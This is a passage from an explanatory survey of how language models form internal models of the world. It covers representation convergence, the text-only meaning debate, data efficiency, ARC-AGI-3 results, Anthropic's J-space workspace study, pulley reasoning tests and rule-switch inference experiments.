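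The agreement between text and images stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the lists grow with the collection, keeping them at 1% of all the pictures. Text and image models thus agree on broad groups, such as cars and animals, but arrange the members of each group differently. The researchers also found that the link between this agreement and the strength of the language model levels off for recent models.

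Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some other common measures of similarity give unrelated networks a score above zero, and that this score rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely. As a result, larger networks can appear to converge even when their concepts have not changed.

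To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recomputed the score many times. They set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated pairs rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 to 0.07. It also lowered the correlation between similarity and the strength of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the vectors. On the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the original.

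However, they used the same small set of 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues argue that ten neighbours out of a thousand already amount to a broad category, so the remaining agreement is again coarse. That seems right, and it means the two criticisms are compatible. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that whether two training runs agree on distances can depend on the training procedure, so two networks could learn equally well from the same data and still disagree on distances.

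Even the coarse agreement may come from human choices in the training data rather than from the structure of the world. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so they chose what to show and what to name. Training a network on images nobody selected, such as continuous footage from a camera on a wild animal, would be a harder test of whether the world alone leads a network to the same categories.

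## How models and people build and use models of a situation

A person has to combine what they know about keys and doors to work out that Anna can't get in without the keys she left in the café. Language models can often do this too, but they learned about keys and doors mostly from text, and from far more text than anyone could read. They also track Anna's situation in a different kind of memory. Some of these differences come from the transformer's design. Others come from the training data or apply only to the particular models researchers tested.

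### Can text alone teach meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because text contains expressions but not the things they are about. They defined meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker wants to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language.

They illustrate this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it doesn't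 know what to suggest.

This has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. GPT-2 gave useless answers to the bear question when Bender and Koller tried it, but current chatbots give sensible advice. The web is full of advice about bears, though, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller also accepted that a system could learn some meaning if its training data contained more than bare text, such as programs paired with tests of what they should do. Developers now train models on this kind of signal, for example by rewarding code that runs correctly. The claim about meaning is harder to test because it doesn't depend on how good the answers are.

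Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Someone understands "postage stamp" by knowing how it relates to letters, post offices and payment. Many words, such as "justice", have meaning even though they don't point to any object. On this view, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other, rather than its training data, to tell whether its words have meaning.

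The main difficulty with this reply is that the same relations can fit different things. If you rotated all the labels on a compass by 90 degrees, north would still be opposite south, and east would still be a quarter turn clockwise from north. A few examples might be enough to establish which direction each word refers to. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models what a word such as "left" meant in a small grid, then tested them on related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could generalise to several words it had not been shown. The grid was itself made of text, so the experiment went only slightly beyond language.

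People also learn a lot from language about what the senses perceive. Gloria Marmor found in 1978 that people who had been blind since early life judged the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, which they can't have learned from seeing colours. Whether they lack part of the meaning of "red" depends on what counts as meaning, and the same is true of language models. Text does seem to teach models something about the world, given the internal maps and boards described earlier. It can still leave large gaps, as the models' poor match with people on touch and movement words suggests.

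### Learning by watching and acting

The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a more practical case against relying on text in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argues that people and animals learn most of what they know about the physical world by observing it and acting in it. This knowledge lets a teenager learn to drive in about 20 hours. People rarely write down that a dropped cup falls, because every reader already knows it.

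LeCun often supports the argument with an estimate that a small child has taken in at least as much data as a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, for a total of about 115 trillion bytes. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each has processed about 90 trillion bytes.

Counting bytes overstates the child's advantage, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next and would compress to very little. LeCun regards this redundancy as useful, since regularities are what a network can learn from. His proposed alternative is a network that predicts the results of actions:

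$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is an internal representation of the current state, $a_t$ is an action, and $P$ is the trained predictor. The system can compare several actions before taking one, much as Craik suggested people do. Because it predicts a representation rather than every pixel, it can leave out details such as the exact movement of leaves.

Researchers at Meta tested this approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories that supplied none of the training data. The tasks were simple, but the results show that a network can learn much of what it needs from watching and learn the effects of actions later. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, as large language models are, so language models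 that learn only from text are limited to it by their training data, not their architecture.

Many leading chatbots are already trained on images as well as text. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months to train a network to match the images with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled which speech went with which picture, it did no better than chance. Training on images can therefore connect words to how things look, but it doesn't teach a network what happens when it pushes something unless the data also include actions.

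### How much data it takes

Language models need far more words than children do. According to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

This gap is partly the developers' choice. In the 2023 BabyLM competition, the best models trained on 100 million words did better on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions. But those tests mostly cover grammar and simple inferences. Large models also learn chemistry, law and dozens of languages, which no child does. Children can see and handle what people are talking about, and evolution has shaped their brains. So the ratio of 100,000 doesn't measure how much better a brain learns from the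 same data.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how quickly a trained system learns the rules of something new. The games come without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and what the goal is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier round of the competition, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out goals among the abilities the games were designed to test.

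In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level that the system completes, the organisers compare its number of actions with a human baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 scores higher than one that takes 100, although both finish the level. The organisers average the level scores within each game, giving some levels more weight, and then average the game scores. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a system solved half of the games.

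People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The models got these scores with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

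*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published in March, describes the games as a test of "world model induction", which means quickly building an internal model of an environment by exploring it. It took the low scores then as a sign of fundamental gaps in how models explore. Scores since then make that interpretation hard to maintain, because at least one system can now work out unfamiliar rules fairly efficiently from a limited number of actions.

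But we can't tell from the scores how it does this. A system could build an internal map of the game, write notes or a program describing the rules, or combine these methods. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games, in which case its quick learning depends on a lot of earlier practice, as a person's does, since most people have played games before. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came entirely from the harness, so success evidently depends a lot on how a system keeps track of what it has already found out.

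### Working memory and the context window

Human working memory usually holds three or four items at a time and loses them within seconds unless the person keeps them in mind. A language model has the whole conversation in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, and attention can directly access the activations at any earlier token. A model can therefore retrieve where Anna left her keys from 10,000 words earlier, while a person would have to remember it or reread the passage.

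Even so, a model may fail to use what is in its context, as with the grids of words that it represented but couldn't reason with. It also has a limited number of layers to work through before it produces the next token. Othello-GPT's eight layers were too few to replay a game move by move. A person can go over a thought silently for as long as they like, while a standard transformer can only continue by producing text and reading it back. This architectural difference matters less than it used to, because many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

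### The J-space

A model's activations also contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the question, such as grammar and line length. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of the activations that functions like a person's conscious thoughts, which people can report and use for many purposes. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives posture control as an example of what the brain does outside this workspace.

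Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ also changes the final layer at that token and the ones after it. For each layer, the researchers averaged this effect over tokens and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

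Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers average over many texts because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with what that text requires. The result is one direction for each token. The researchers call the vectors they can build from a few of these directions, usually up to 25, the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

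When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in its J-space, although it isn't in the prompt or the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

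The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes the words. To test whether the J-space was special, the researchers found each hidden step without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the step in different ways. They then split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside made up 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of prompts, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the swap from changing the J-space in later layers.

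Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
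| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Spot a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar in eight passages. So the model must also represent the language somewhere else, in a form it can use to write Spanish but not to name the language.

Another experiment used text with lines of equal length. The model could break its lines at the right place without any number appearing in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear there. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

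The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. The model still did well on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text was positive, but at the strongest setting it failed nearly all the questions with a hidden step. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Written reasoning seems to replace some of what the J-space does, much as paper helps a person who has too many pulleys to keep in mind.

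### How far the workspace comparison goes

About 25 of the J-space's directions are typically active at once, but several often belong to one idea, so this count isn't directly comparable to the three or four items a person can hold in mind. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, before the model had read most of them. This looks more like holding the general idea of animals in mind than remembering 80 separate words.

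The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, call the study a landmark, but they also point out important differences between the model and the brain (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The brain's workspace depends on signals that pass back and forth between areas and can keep a thought going, which a transformer largely lacks. In people, a faint stimulus also tends to enter awareness completely or not at all. After Dehaene and Naccache raised this, the Anthropic researchers gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the two names, while later layers settled on one country, which partly resembles the all-or-nothing effect in people.

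Tait goes further in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* and denies that there is any workspace, because later layers send nothing back to earlier ones while the model processes a token. Erik Hoel, who also studies consciousness, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that the J-space can't be tested as a measure of consciousness. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises his criticism that the researchers dropped most of global workspace theory's requirements except those that come with being able to report something. Hoel also notes that an older, simpler lens finds much of the same structure, and Gurnee and colleagues accept this.

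These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about consciousness, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. They matter less for explaining how a model works through a problem. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that models store intermediate results in such a space, and treats the comparison with a global workspace as a separate, philosophical claim. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings in a model with public weights, so they don't seem to be unique to Claude.

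The lens yields only a list of words, which is a more serious limit for anyone looking for mental models. If "plate", "cup" and "left" are all active, the list doesn't show which object is on the left, but Johnson-Laird's layouts do. The lens also misses ideas that no single token names. The researchers can't predict which tasks will use the J-space, and some of the words the lens shows make no sense to them. We know that a model can hold and use an intermediate idea, but because of these limits we know much less about how it combines several ideas to represent a situation.

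Human working memory can also hold images and movements, while the J-space consists of words by design. Models may have a similar workspace for images that this lens can't detect. Or they may rely on words because words are nearly all they take in and produce. In that case, the difference would come from training, and models that also generate images might develop a more visual workspace.

### Pulleys described in code

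Hegarty's experiments suggested that people work out a pulley system one link at a time. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) used pulleys to test language models, but asked about mechanical advantage, which measures how much a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 2, you need half the force but have to pull the rope twice as far.

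The models received each pulley system as code for drawing a diagram, without the picture. The researchers varied the number of pulleys separately from the mechanical advantage by adding pulleys that only redirect the rope. They also varied features that don't matter, such as ceiling height, and added unconnected parts. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024 five times on each of the resulting 810 diagrams.

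The mechanical advantage was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time. Their estimates rose with the true value, but mostly because they rose with the number of pulleys. After the researchers controlled for pulley count and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose clearly with the true mechanical advantage. Counting pulleys is a reasonable shortcut, but it ignores how the rope runs.

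In the next study, the models had to choose between a working system and one with the same parts placed at random. They chose the working one 81% of the time, with rates from 71% for GPT-4o to 92% for Claude 3 Opus. Their explanations were often wrong. For example, GPT-4 chose the correct system but gave as its reason that it had more pulleys, although both had three. An earlier abstract, *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), had treated this kind of result as evidence that LLMs build internal models that their explanations don't reflect.

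A third study made that look less convincing. Its faulty systems had connected parts, but pulling the rope put no force on the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus chose the working system only 51% of the time on average. GPT-4o scored 55%, slightly better than chance, but it didn't tend to get the same pairs right when the researchers swapped left and right. In the previous study, the models had probably identified the random systems by their disordered appearance, without following the force through the rope.

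This result does not show that language models in general can't simulate a machine. The researchers tested only two older models in the last study, and counted "both systems are equal" as a wrong answer. They also didn't give people the same code. Most people would probably need to draw the diagram before they could answer, so the test combines reading coordinates with understanding pulleys. Still, reading code can't be the only problem, because *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models of the time also did badly with pictures of pulleys, and often couldn't predict whether a weight would rise or fall. Newer models need testing with both code and pictures before anyone can attribute the failure to the architecture or to a lack of physical experience.

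### Noticing that the rules have switched

Someone who finds that one control on an unfamiliar computer works backwards may guess that the others do too. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests whether language models make this kind of inference. In its task, the player sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. After 15 to 32 turns, the correct answers for all four words switch without warning.

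The first answer after a switch is nearly always wrong. A player who realises that the rules have switched can then get the other three words right on the first try, while one who learns each word separately will get them wrong too. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the first new word after the initial mistake, pooled across all the switches in the session.

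The study compared 41 people with 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen series, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and played about 30 sessions each. People showed inference much more often than the open models, which did so in only about 16% of their sessions. That share tended to rise with model size, with a correlation of 0.83. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better than the open ones, but they played only 27 sessions in total.

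The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers excluded 17 of the 58 people for getting less than 80% of their answers right, while a model only had to do better than chance just before the switches. Zeng and Wang also stress that people and models recovered equally suddenly in the sessions that showed inference, but this is partly because they selected those sessions for quick recovery.

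The activations of the open models are more informative. For each word $i$, one can subtract its average activation under the first set of rules from its average under the second, which gives a direction $d_i$ for the switch. If the model represents the rules separately from the words, these directions should be nearly parallel. Roughly speaking, the researchers measured this with the average cosine between them:

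$$\text{PS} = \text{average of } \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|} \quad \text{over pairs of different words}$$

They also trained a probe on the activations for two of the words to tell which rules were in force, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% in those without. The parallelism score was also higher in sessions with inference, at 0.50 compared with 0.41. Probes could identify the words themselves almost perfectly in both kinds of session. Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, had shown a similar arrangement in people who made this kind of inference.

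However, even in sessions without inference, probes correctly identified the current rules about 90% of the time just before each new word appeared. The models therefore often had the information but failed to apply it to the next word, so a model's failure in this task doesn't prove that it missed the switch.

Zeng and Wang then changed the models' weights in two ways. When they trained the models to predict the text of other sessions, with different words and orders, the share of new sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the directions became more parallel. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to make the directions more parallel, not to predict any text, and the share rose to 43.2%. This second kind of training clearly helped when applied to the middle or higher layers, but it had little effect when applied only to the lower layers, which shows that extra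 training of this kind was not enough by itself.

The training that encouraged parallel directions used labels showing which rules were in force, so the models didn't develop that arrangement unaided. But both kinds of training made inference much more common while the layers and attention heads stayed the same, so the low rate in the original models can't be a fixed limit of the transformer. People may do well on a first attempt because they have met many similar switches before, such as driving on the other side of the road abroad, while the models needed practice on this particular game.
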